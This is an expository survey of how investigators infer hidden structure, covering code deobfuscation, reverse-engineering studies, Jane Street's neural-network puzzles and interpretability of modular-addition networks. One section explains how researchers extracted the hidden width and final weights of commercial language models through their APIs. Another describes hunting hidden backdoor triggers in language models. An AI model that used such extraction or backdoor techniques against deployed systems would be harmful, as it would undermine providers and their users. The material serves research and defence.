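Obfuscation tools often replace a simple calculation with a complicated one that has the same result. For example, *x* + *y* equals (*x* ⊕ *y*) + 2(*x* ∧ *y*), where ∧ gives 1 only where both numbers' binary digits are 1. With *x* = 6 and *y* = 3, the XOR is 5 and the ∧ is 2, so the result is 5 + 4, or 9. A tool can expand a single addition into a page of operations by applying many such identities in turn.

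Instead of reading the disguised code, an investigator can run it on sample inputs. The inputs 10 and 5 give 15, which fits both *x* + *y* and *x* ⊕ *y*. The inputs 6 and 3 give 9, which rules out XOR, and after a few more samples addition is the only short formula left. *Sciduction* (2012) describes this approach for malicious software. The method uses the disguised code only to generate input-output pairs, then searches for a short program without loops that reproduces them. The number of samples it needs depends on what the code computes, not on how thoroughly the code is disguised.

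In 2017 Tim Blazytko and colleagues published Syntia, a tool that searches for such formulas automatically. It builds candidate formulas step by step, scores each by how close its outputs are to the observed ones, and searches the promising branches more. The scores serve the same purpose as the clicks in Herbert Simon's safe. Syntia recovered 489 of 500 random expressions (98%) that the researchers had disguised with identities like the one above. It also recovered more than 94% of the arithmetic building blocks in programs protected by two commercial obfuscators.

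This success depended on the original formulas being short. Moritz Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues designed Loki, an obfuscation system published in 2022, to remove that advantage. Loki merges several calculations into one larger function with more inputs, and a key selects which calculation takes effect. The merged function has no equivalent as short as the original formulas for a search to find. Disguising *x* + *y* further would not have helped, because its inputs and outputs would still be those of an addition. Against Loki, the success rate of this kind of search fell to 19%.

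The 98% and 19% figures come from different experiments with different expressions, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of Loki's effect. A drop is still what one would expect, because searching by input and output relies on a simple function underneath the complicated code, and it works less well when the function itself is complicated. The protection also slows the program, because the computer has to evaluate the larger function every time.

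A formula that fits all the samples can also be wrong, because random samples will almost certainly miss a single exceptional input, as with the keypad. An investigator can sometimes rule out such an exception by using an automated prover to check that the formula and the code agree on every input, but the prover then has to analyze the disguised code, which sampling was meant to avoid.

### The hidden width of commercial language models

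A language model produces a score, called a *logit*, for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It may score 50,000 or more tokens, but it calculates all the scores from a much smaller number of activations in its last hidden layer, called the model's *hidden width*. In 2024 several companies sold access to models without disclosing the hidden width. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that outsiders could work it out from the scores.

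If the last hidden layer has the activations *h* and the final step multiplies them by a table of weights *W*, the scores are *Wh*. Take a model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2. Three prompts might give these scores:

- 1, 2, 0, 3;
- 0, 1, 1, 1;
- 2, 3, −1, 5.

The third list is twice the first minus the second. Every further list would also be a combination of the first two, because two activations can vary in only two independent ways. Four unrelated scores would almost never fit this pattern. The number of independent lists, called the *rank*, therefore gives the width. For a real model, one collects more lists than the suspected width and sees where the rank stops growing.

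Because of rounding, the scores are never exact combinations of one another, so the researchers instead measured how strongly the scores vary in each independent direction and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia 1.4B, a model whose design is public, the drop came almost exactly at the 2,048th direction, which matches the true width. For another known model, with a width of 768, the method reported 757. The rank counts only the directions that the outputs use, so it is a lower bound on the width. A layer with a few nearly unused directions will look slightly narrower than it is.

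In this case, anyone who knew the standard design of language models already knew that the scores had to have low rank. It was unclear whether outsiders could detect this through a commercial interface that returned only part of the scores. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and recovered the whole final table of weights. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ChatGPT used at the time.

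The recovered table is determined only up to certain symmetries. Multiplying *W* by any invertible matrix and changing the activations to compensate leaves the scores the same. Memory banks have the same ambiguity, since several sets of XORs describe one mapping. The outputs determine how many activations there are but not what each one stands for.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI had let customers raise or lower a token's score and see the effect in the reported probabilities, which made it possible to reconstruct the missing scores. After the change, the reported probabilities no longer reflected these adjustments. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a different defence, which alters the scores slightly so that nobody can estimate the rank accurately. The alterations must be small enough to keep the model useful.

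Later research has looked for low rank beyond the final layer. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any language model whose distribution over whole texts has low rank, if the algorithm can choose opening text and query how the model continues it. The theorem covers simplified models such as hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces the text. It doesn't show that commercial language models have low-rank distributions.

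*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranges a model's scores in a grid, with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations several tokens long, and finds that the grid is approximately low-rank. This method doesn't use the model's weights. The width of the last layer guarantees low rank only for a single next token. Nothing in the standard design requires it for longer continuations, so the finding is an observation about trained models rather than a consequence of their design.

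## How human and AI investigators use the assumption

Published accounts of attacks on chips and ciphers mostly describe the guesses that worked. Several research groups have instead watched reverse engineers at work to see where their guesses come from and when they abandon them.

### Reading as little as possible

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, interviewed 16 experienced reverse engineers for about 70 minutes each. Participants chose a program they had recently analysed and repeated the work, nearly all on a shared screen, while the interviewer asked about their decisions. Some looked for vulnerabilities and others studied malware, but they worked in the same three phases:

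1. Overview: 15 of the 16 began by listing the program's text strings and its calls to the operating system and other libraries, to decide which parts to look at.
2. Scanning: they skimmed those parts for *beacons*, familiar patterns that suggest what a piece of code does.
3. Experiment: once they had a specific hypothesis, 13 of them ran the program under chosen conditions to test it. The result usually sent them back to scanning.

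One participant noticed that a short function counted from 0 to 51, which suggested a deck of cards. It also used a variable called "hold", which suggested poker, so he stopped reading and moved on. Another explained that anyone can identify MD5, a common hash function, by searching the web for the constants it starts from. Both methods identify a function from a few details. Fifteen participants formed hypotheses by recognising something they had seen before. The researchers never saw a participant read more than 50 lines of code one by one.

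A beacon can mislead, so some participants tested the guesses they based on one. One participant suspected that a piece of malware used the cipher Blowfish. He downloaded a public version, compared its structure with the malware's, and ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the malware's author had changed the cipher. Another participant thought a program might read a piece of memory before anything had been written there. He traced the four paths through the relevant function and found that two wrote to the memory and the other two made the program exit, so he dropped the idea.

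These participants already knew how their projects had ended. The interviewer asked them to include steps that led nowhere, but people forget such steps and may prefer to demonstrate a success. In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by recording 72 people analysing two programs they had never seen. An online tool blurred everything except the *basic block* under the mouse pointer. A basic block is a run of instructions that the computer always executes from start to finish.

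The two programs had 155 basic blocks, of which 94 mattered for the solution. The median expert never looked at 24 blocks, while the median novice skipped only six. Experts dismissed about 22% of blocks after a single look of less than two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. On average, experts made 1,368 visits to blocks and novices made 4,326. According to *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yona similarly told Nanda that beginners follow every variable, whereas experts guess what a part does and look closely only where it matters.

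Mantovani and colleagues weakened this comparison by defining experts as anyone who finished both programs within 172 minutes, so the experts were bound to be faster. The programs were also short, and the researchers had added irrelevant functions that a practised reader could spot. Skipping dull-looking code is efficient in such programs, but it would miss a trigger hidden in an error message.

### When checking takes longer than guessing

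Experts in reverse-engineering chips mostly work for government agencies and a few specialised companies, and researchers can rarely recruit them. For *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2020), Becker, Wiesen and colleagues instead trained students at Ruhr University Bochum for 14 weeks and selected eight of the best. These eight had to remove a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership, from a circuit with 4,653 components. They had the paper describing the watermarking scheme, so they knew the structure existed and what it looked like. Fifty components were plausible candidates, and 30 of those carried the watermark.

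All eight succeeded, in 254 minutes on average. They had a correct description of the hidden structure but still spent 58% of their time telling real instances from lookalikes. They spent another 12% finding the candidates and 30% removing the watermark.

The fastest student needed 169 minutes and the slowest 398, although both put the right idea for finding candidates into their first script. Trouble extracting data from the components later held up the fastest student for ten minutes and the slowest for 72. The slowest had chosen a more complicated method and spent half an hour inspecting irrelevant components. Programming skill doesn't explain the gap, since 73% of the slowest student's scripts were free of syntax errors, compared with 47% of the fastest student's. One outside expert did the same task in 162 minutes, which suggests that the students were a reasonable substitute for experts,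 but nine people are too few for statistics.

The Bochum researchers have continued this work. In *The Anatomy of Hardware Reverse Engineering*, Walendy, Rummel and colleagues (2022) coded 2,445 log entries from eight students and an expert to build a more detailed model of how they solve problems. *REVERSIM* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source environment for controlled experiments, and *I see an IC* (Walendy, Becker and colleagues, 2024) combines eye tracking with asking people to think aloud.

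None of these studies measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Reverse engineers have trouble managing their hypotheses, according to the interviews in *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020), and someone who loses track of a hypothesis may also lose track of the evidence against it. The nearest measurement concerns ordinary programmers. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes a field study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues in which about 70% of the actions that developers later had to undo, redo or discard involved some cognitive bias. That figure covers many kinds of bias and doesn't show that bias caused the mistakes.

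### A neural network that computed a hash

The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network as a puzzle and later told the story of one solver, a university student called Alex. The puzzle most likely appeared in February 2025. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), another solver's write-up, gives the date as February 2026. But in its account, Jane Street wrote that the puzzle had appeared the previous year and announced a follow-up puzzle, which someone had solved by 19 February 2026.

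Solvers received the complete network, which had about 2,500 linear layers (2,721 according to the other write-up). It took a short text and returned 0 for almost every input, including the sample "vegetable dog". Jane Street had designed it so that the usual method of working backwards from a desired output would fail.

Alex saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers. Training almost never produces such weights, so he concluded that someone had built the network by hand for a specific calculation. This assumption cost him nothing and let him read the last two layers. They compared 16 numbers with 16 fixed targets. For a number *v* and its target *x*, they computed

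ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2 × ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If *v* equals *x*, the result is 0 − 0 + 1, or 1. If *v* is larger by 3, it is 2 − 6 + 4, or 0, and if *v* is smaller, all three terms are 0. The network added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so the output was positive only if all 16 numbers matched.

#### Shrinking the network

Alex now needed an input that would produce the 16 targets. He spent hours looking for small circuits he could read and found none that helped. Then he translated the network into equations and constraints for a solver program, but the program did not finish.

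He decided that the network was simpler than it looked and tried to shrink it. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the nodes only passed a value along, so he removed them. He also merged nodes that received identical inputs. These steps reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 without changing what it computed, but the solver still didn't finish. Next he worked out the range of values each node could take and switched to a different type of solver, which tracks true-or-false variables. In a day, the new solver reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000, then got stuck.

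Alex was right that a much smaller equivalent network existed, and he found one. But he wrongly expected a smaller network to be easy to run backwards. He had spent many days on an accurate simplification that didn't help him solve the puzzle.

#### Thinking about the designer

He then asked what kind of puzzle someone would build. He reasoned that it had to have a solution and that, since his solvers had failed, its designer had probably chosen a function that is hard to reverse. Hash functions are the standard example. The layer widths followed a pattern that repeated exactly 32 times, so he asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation and learned that nearly all of them do.

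That was a weak clue, because it fitted many candidates and the standard description of MD5 has 64 steps. But it suggested a quick test. Alex fed a text into the network, computed several hashes of the same text with ordinary programs, and compared them with the values just before the final check. Only MD5 matched. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, so the probability of an accidental match is 1 in 2^128.

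Another clue was that the network accepted at most 55 characters. MD5 processes text in 64-byte blocks and reserves nine bytes for an end marker and the text's length, so the longest text that fits in one block is 55 characters. Several other hash functions have the same limit, so this clue would have pointed to the family but not specifically to MD5.

By thinking about the designer, Alex quickly found what he had not found in days of simplification. But the premise was less certain than he thought, because Jane Street had published the puzzle without being sure it was solvable.

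#### A bug that looked like a clue

The network's hash was wrong for texts of about 32 characters or more. Alex suspected that the designer had left this flaw as a way in, and spent two days tracing it. He matched every neuron to a variable in MD5 and found the error in the first seven layers, which store the length of the text in bits. A byte can hold at most 255, so a length of 384 should be stored as 128, 1, 0, 0, meaning 128 + 1 × 256, but the network stored it as 384, 0, 0, 0.

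He still couldn't reverse the hash. When he wrote to Jane Street about his findings, he learned that the bug was an accident. After the two days, he could follow the algorithm through the layers and say where it went wrong. This was much better evidence that the network worked by computing MD5, but he didn't need it to solve the puzzle.

Assuming that the designer put things there for a reason had helped him with the hash but misled him about the bug. A pattern that repeats exactly 32 times rarely appears by accident, whereas mistakes are common in large hand-built systems. The bug was therefore about as likely without a hidden purpose as with one.

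The answer was two lower-case English words separated by a space, as the sample input hinted. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words and given up when none matched. That failure was weak evidence against the approach, because the list was too short to contain both words. He found the answer with a longer list. Giving up may have been his worst mistake. A list of 100,000 words gives 10 billion pairs, which a computer that checks 10 million hashes a second can go through in 17 minutes.

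### Puzzles in trained models

Experience with designed puzzles can also suggest the wrong kind of answer. In 2026 Jane Street challenged solvers to find the inputs that triggered hidden behaviour in several language models. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) describes first assuming there would be a "flag", such as a password or an identification code, as in security competitions. Kruger spent considerable effort asking the models to reveal one before realising that the assumption was wrong.

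The submission reports solutions for all three main models. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, this conflicts with Jane Street's official results, in which about 15 people found the trigger in the warm-up model and three fully solved the first main model, but nobody fully identified the hidden behaviour of the other two. Most solvers couldn't find a trigger even though they knew one existed.

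The warm-up model's designers intended the first 15 digits of π as its trigger, but general mentions of "pi" often triggered it too. The model had learned something broader than they intended, so an investigator who correctly guessed their intention would still have been wrong about the model.

### People working with language models

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help reverse engineers. The researchers observed 24 experts and 24 novices for a total of 109 hours. Each participant analysed two programs of similar difficulty, one with a language model and one without, and wrote an explanation that the researchers marked out of 8. Participants could read the code but not run it.

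With a model's help, novices gained understanding 98% faster, measured in points per minute, and were statistically indistinguishable from experts. The experts did not improve significantly, and false statements in the models' output sometimes harmed their work, especially when they were looking for vulnerabilities.

The models were most useful for recognising well-known algorithms, the kind of shortcut that identified MD5 in Alex's puzzle. When they named functions that implement such algorithms, 85% of the names were right, compared with 66% for people. On other functions the models scored 57% and people 65%, a difference that could be chance.

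They also produced many unhelpful labels. Experts working with a model averaged 84 names, comments and other annotations, up from 54. People who added more annotations by hand tended to understand the program better, but those with more annotations directly from a model did not. A plausible name makes code look simpler whether or not the reader has understood it. For the same reason, the results of *BinXSight* (2026) should be treated with caution. In that study, 27 reverse engineers gave good ratings to automatic summaries of unknown programs, but the ratings don't show whether the summaries led them to correct conclusions.

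### Language models working alone

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave language models three kinds of black box:

- programs that transform a list of numbers, for example by returning the third one;
- formal languages, which are rules for valid strings, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs;
- an equation from economics that scores baskets of goods, where the model learns only which of two baskets scores higher.

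In the passive version, the model received between 2 and 100 random examples and had to describe the rule. In the active version, it started with ten examples and then chose up to 50 queries. For the programs and languages, a second model marked the description out of 10. For the equation, the researchers measured how far the estimated numbers were from the true ones.

With passive data, GPT-4o did best at about ten examples and gained little from further ones. The researchers compared it with statistical algorithms that assign a probability to each possible rule and update those probabilities with every example. The algorithms started lower on the program and language tasks but kept improving, and eventually did better than GPT-4o on all three tasks.

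The statistical programs had an advantage because their lists of possible rules were sure to include the correct one. In the tasks involving programs and languages, they also treated shorter rules as more probable from the start. The simplicity assumption was true by construction for them, so the comparison shows both how valuable the assumption is when it is correct and how poorly GPT-4o used its data.

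Researchers examined 20 of GPT-4o's worst passive answers for each kind of box and found two common failures. *Overcomplication* means reading too much into the data and proposing a needlessly complex rule, often based on knowledge that doesn't apply. *Overlooking* means ignoring some of the data or settling for a vague rule.

| Black box | Overcomplication | Overlooking | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
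| List programs | 17 | 3 or fewer | 3 or fewer |
| Formal languages | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Equation | 4 or fewer | 16 | 4 or fewer |

Suppose a box turns the list 4, 9, 2, 7 into 2, and 8, 1, 5 into 5. "Return the third number" explains both results. So does the overcomplicated rule "return the smallest of four numbers, or the middle-sized of three". More random examples might take a while to separate the two rules, but someone who suspects the second can try 1, 2, 3, 4, which gives 3 under the simple rule and 1 under the other.

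Choosing its own queries improved GPT-4o's results on all three kinds of box. In one case, the hidden rule required equal numbers of As and Bs, followed by twice as many Cs. The model's first rule let the numbers of As and Bs vary independently. The model then tested several strings with unequal numbers and corrected its rule after the box rejected most of them.

Part of the benefit came from models choosing their own queries. When the researchers gave a fresh copy of GPT-4o the same queries and answers, it did worse than the copy that had chosen them. Llama 3.3 improved with its own queries but gained little or nothing from GPT-4o's. A query is most useful when it could refute the investigator's current hypothesis.

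Analysing the evidence before each round of queries also raised the average score, from 43.4 to 50.8 for list programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 for formal languages. But when GPT-4o had to write its hypothesis as a Python program, its score on the list programs fell to 19.2. The marking scheme may exaggerate overcomplication, since half the marks for list programs were for a simple description with no unused parts. A correct but clumsy answer would lose some of those marks.

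Geng and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering, but did not do significantly better. All these models date from 2024 or January 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which found the shortcut through seven rounds of AES, designed its own experiments and noticed when it had used the wrong chance baseline. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.6, without web search, to put the scrambled layers of Jane Street's successor puzzle back in order. These successes show that newer models can find hidden structure in much harder systems, but they don't measure how often the models propose a structure that isn't there.

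### Limiting the cost of a wrong guess

Yona plans for many guesses to be wrong. Yona starts a project by drawing a map with the final goal at its root, such as getting a system to accept a false password, and adding as many routes to that goal as come to mind. After roughly comparing the benefits and drawbacks of the routes, Yona picks one and predicts how long it will take. Yona begins each day by writing down a question, and the answer usually leads to the next day's question.

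When the predicted time is up, Yona returns to the map, even with ideas left to try, and chooses whichever route now looks most promising. This may be one Yona abandoned earlier, even if others remain unexplored. Yona follows this rule because an investigator in the middle of a problem can't easily tell a dead end from a solution that is one step away, and partial progress is only weak evidence. With his word list, for example, Alex dropped the correct approach after one attempt and returned to it only when an email from Jane Street prompted him.

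The routine depends on reasonable time estimates. Yona treats repeated overoptimism as a sign that the investigator has misunderstood the problem, and recommends a mentor or a break for people who are stuck. Some checks before a search can also save time. One of Votipka's participants had lost time on attacks that a program's built-in defences made impossible, and now looks up those defences first.

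Elhage once failed at a small task by insisting on understanding every component first, and also warns against skipping easier methods. In the post on Made of Bugs, Elhage describes studying a crash by reading raw memory and machine instructions, until a colleague found a version of the program with debugging information and used an ordinary debugger. People who are good at difficult methods tend to use them too soon. Elhage advises trying an upgrade, a debugger or a few changes to a working example first, and reverse engineering only if those fail.

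Readers criticised Elhage for tracking down a memory leak by searching through raw memory instead of trying standard leak detectors first. But the search found the bug, and Elhage isn't certain that the detectors would have.

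## Experiments where the right answer is known

Someone who draws the wrong conclusion about a real system may never find out. In a known-answer test, they can check their conclusion, because somebody already understands the system or planted the structure in it.

### Neuroscience methods on a video-game chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested standard methods of brain research on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing. A simulation based on this map is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then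 analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

The researchers knew what the methods should find, because computer science students learn how such a processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to change numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

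Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 others stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. Those 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and a different game would probably give a different list. Disabling some of them did stop only Donkey Kong, but it would be wrong to infer, by the usual reasoning, that their function is specific to that game.

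The other methods had similar results:

| Method | What it seemed to show | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several types with different jobs | The chip has one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflect a mixture of local and global circuitry |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | None of the five examples relates directly to brightness |
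| Correlating pairs of transistors | Transistors act almost independently | Independence fails badly as a prediction for 64 transistors together |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products and reveal little about the flow of information |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | A map of influences between regions | Some influences are real, but the map for Pitfall lacks the accumulator's effect on the registers |
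| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components follow the chip's clock and its read-write signal | The signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

In their final analysis, Jonas and Kording set the number of components to six by hand because that gave the most interpretable results. They then compared each component with 25 known signals. A few good matches among 150 comparisons are less impressive than they look. The researchers could at least check what the matching signals did on the chip, whereas neuroscientists have no list of known signals for the brain.

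Jonas and Kording advise caution in generalising from the chip to the brain, because brains are noisier, far more parallel and a product of evolution. But they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and researchers can run any experiment on it.

The poor results may be due more to the experiments than to the methods. Starting a game uses many functions of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was executing. Their study is therefore evidence mainly against common ways of using these methods. They judged the results against a textbook understanding of the chip and did not score the methods numerically.

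The chip has a compact description, so the claim that a simple structure existed was true. According to Jonas and Kording, the most obvious help would have been a better theory, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for an adder. Similarly, they argue that if the brain is simple, someone can guess a model and test it, but if it isn't, this approach may never find the right model.

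### A network that adds on a circle

Small neural networks that do arithmetic offer a different kind of test. Researchers can test every input and know the correct output for each, but nobody wrote the algorithm the network uses, so there is no textbook account to compare with.

The most-studied task is *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71 = 13. The ordinary sum is 126, which is 13 more than 113.

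The first detailed study was *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Nanda's team trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The model soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

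Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds angles, a method later known as the *clock*. It does this at several *frequencies*, which determine how far apart successive numbers lie on the circle. At frequency 14, each step of 1 covers 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°. The sum 55 + 71 then works as follows:

1. The network converts each number to an angle and stores its sine and cosine. The angle for 55 is 293.1°, and the angle for 71 is 286.7° (after removing full turns).
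2. It combines them with the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and a similar one for the sine. The cosine comes to about −0.77 and belongs to the angle 219.8°, which is 293.1° + 286.7° minus a full turn.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 219.8°. The angle for 13 is also 219.8°, so 13 gets the highest possible score, 1.

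At this frequency, 21 lies only 3.2° from 13 and scores 0.998, just below the correct answer's score of 1. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores about 1.4.

The evidence for a simple structure seemed strong. The network's weights and activations varied in regular waves, and a sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimises. Removing everything except those five frequencies reduced the loss to 70% below that of the complete network.

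Nanda and colleagues also used the description to study training. The waves formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. The sudden improvement came when the network discarded its memorised answers. Training included *weight decay*, which continually shrinks the weights, and the circular method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked. The network therefore had a simple structure partly because the training procedure favoured one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), later researchers explained grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one, and this account correctly predicted further effects.

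### A second way to use the same circle

The clock algorithm has to multiply sines and cosines of the two inputs. A transformer can do this with *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much to take from each part of the input. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was held fixed, so that it simply added the two inputs' representations. Both models learned addition modulo 59 and arranged the numbers on circles, but the one with fixed attention had no easy way to multiply.

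Zhong and colleagues proposed that the network uses another method, the *pizza*. On a clock face, measuring angles clockwise from 12, the 10 is at 300° and the 3 is at 90°. The point halfway between them lies inside the circle, in the direction 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1, which is the sum of 10 and 3 on a clock. The midpoint of 8 and 5 lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°, but doubling that gives 390°, which is also the position of 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

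The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock face, which has no direction, so it doesn't indicate the answer, 2. Midpoints close to the centre give a weak signal. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is 0.97 of the way from the centre to the edge, while that of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 of the way. A pizza network should therefore give the answer 1 a higher score for 0 + 1 than for 10 + 3, whereas a clock network should score it equally for both.

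In the network with fixed attention, the scores depended on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza algorithm predicts, but they showed no such pattern in the standard network. Zhong and colleagues also changed each input's representation slightly and measured the effect on the scores. A pizza network adds the two representations first, so changing either should have the same effect. The two effects had a similarity of 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the standard one. Finally, they kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network and compared the remaining scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%.

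Someone who knew only the clock algorithm could have mistaken this network for a clock, because they would have found the right circles and frequencies, and a formula that explained 75% of its behaviour. Removing one of those frequencies would have damaged the network under either algorithm, so Nanda's main intervention couldn't have exposed the mistake. Tests for which the two algorithms predict different results did expose it.

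Keeping only one circle also reduced the network's accuracy to 32.8%, and it failed completely when the inputs differed by particular amounts. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because inputs that lie opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. The standard network reached 100% accuracy with three circles.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set between the two extremes. Networks with weak attention tended to learn pizzas, those with strong attention tended to learn clocks, and some may have combined the two. But even for this small task, the two algorithms described a minority of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, as did only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

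### Attempts to reunite the clock and the pizza

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a description that covers both. They found that each neuron in the first layer adds a wave that depends on one input to a wave that depends on the other, then applies the ReLU. Such a neuron responds to a group of numbers that are neighbours on its circle, such as 5, 13 and 21 at frequency 14. Each frequency narrows the answer to one such group, and only the correct answer belongs to the right group at every frequency.

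They named this the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*, after a theorem for reconstructing a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A modulus of 113 is prime and has no such factors, so the networks use groups of nearby numbers instead of exact remainders.

This description predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues' formula implies that, for a modulus of 113, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer's score of 4 exceeds every other score by more than 0.4. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in clock, pizza and simpler networks did grow roughly this way over a wide range of moduli.

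In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock occurs at all. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. For every pair of inputs, they plotted the combined activity, before the ReLU, of all the neurons with the same frequency, instead of examining single neurons. A clock should put the points on the edge of a circle, but in both networks the points filled a disc, as in the pizza algorithm, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. A different design, which keeps the two inputs apart instead of adding them, produced a doughnut shape that needs four dimensions.

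They also proved that neurons of the simple form above can't produce a clock if the positions of their waves meet certain symmetry conditions. Nearly all the trained networks met these conditions, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. If they are right, ordinary training doesn't produce the mechanism described by the explanation that began this research, even though four lines of evidence supported that explanation.

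The question is still open. The two kinds of network gave different results in Zhong's tests, which still has to be reconciled with the shape their first layers share. The abstract account is also compatible with more mechanisms, so confirming it reveals less about how a particular network calculates. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes the algorithm as an application of trigonometric identities. In all these accounts the networks use waves at a few frequencies, but the accounts differ on how the networks combine them.

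### Shuffling five cards

Researchers disagreed more sharply over a related task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a collection a *group*, and the numbers from 0 to 112 form another under addition modulo 113. A network for this task receives two rearrangements and has to output the combined one, which, unlike a sum, depends on their order.

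*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the clock to all such groups. A *representation* of a group assigns each element a matrix, or square table of numbers, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, which gives the clock. According to the paper, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer by how well its matrix matches the product.

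Their main network used two representations of the card group, one with 4 × 4 matrices and one with single numbers. The tables that convert inputs into activations could have varied in 120 independent directions but used only 17, with 16 for the matrices and 1 for the single numbers. Two patterns predicted by the theory accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Removing these patterns ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest of the variation did no harm.

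*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same design and task but reached a different conclusion. Plots of individual neurons showed that many took only a few distinct values, each shared by a set of rearrangements called a *coset*. One coset, for example, contains every rearrangement that moves card 1 to position 5.

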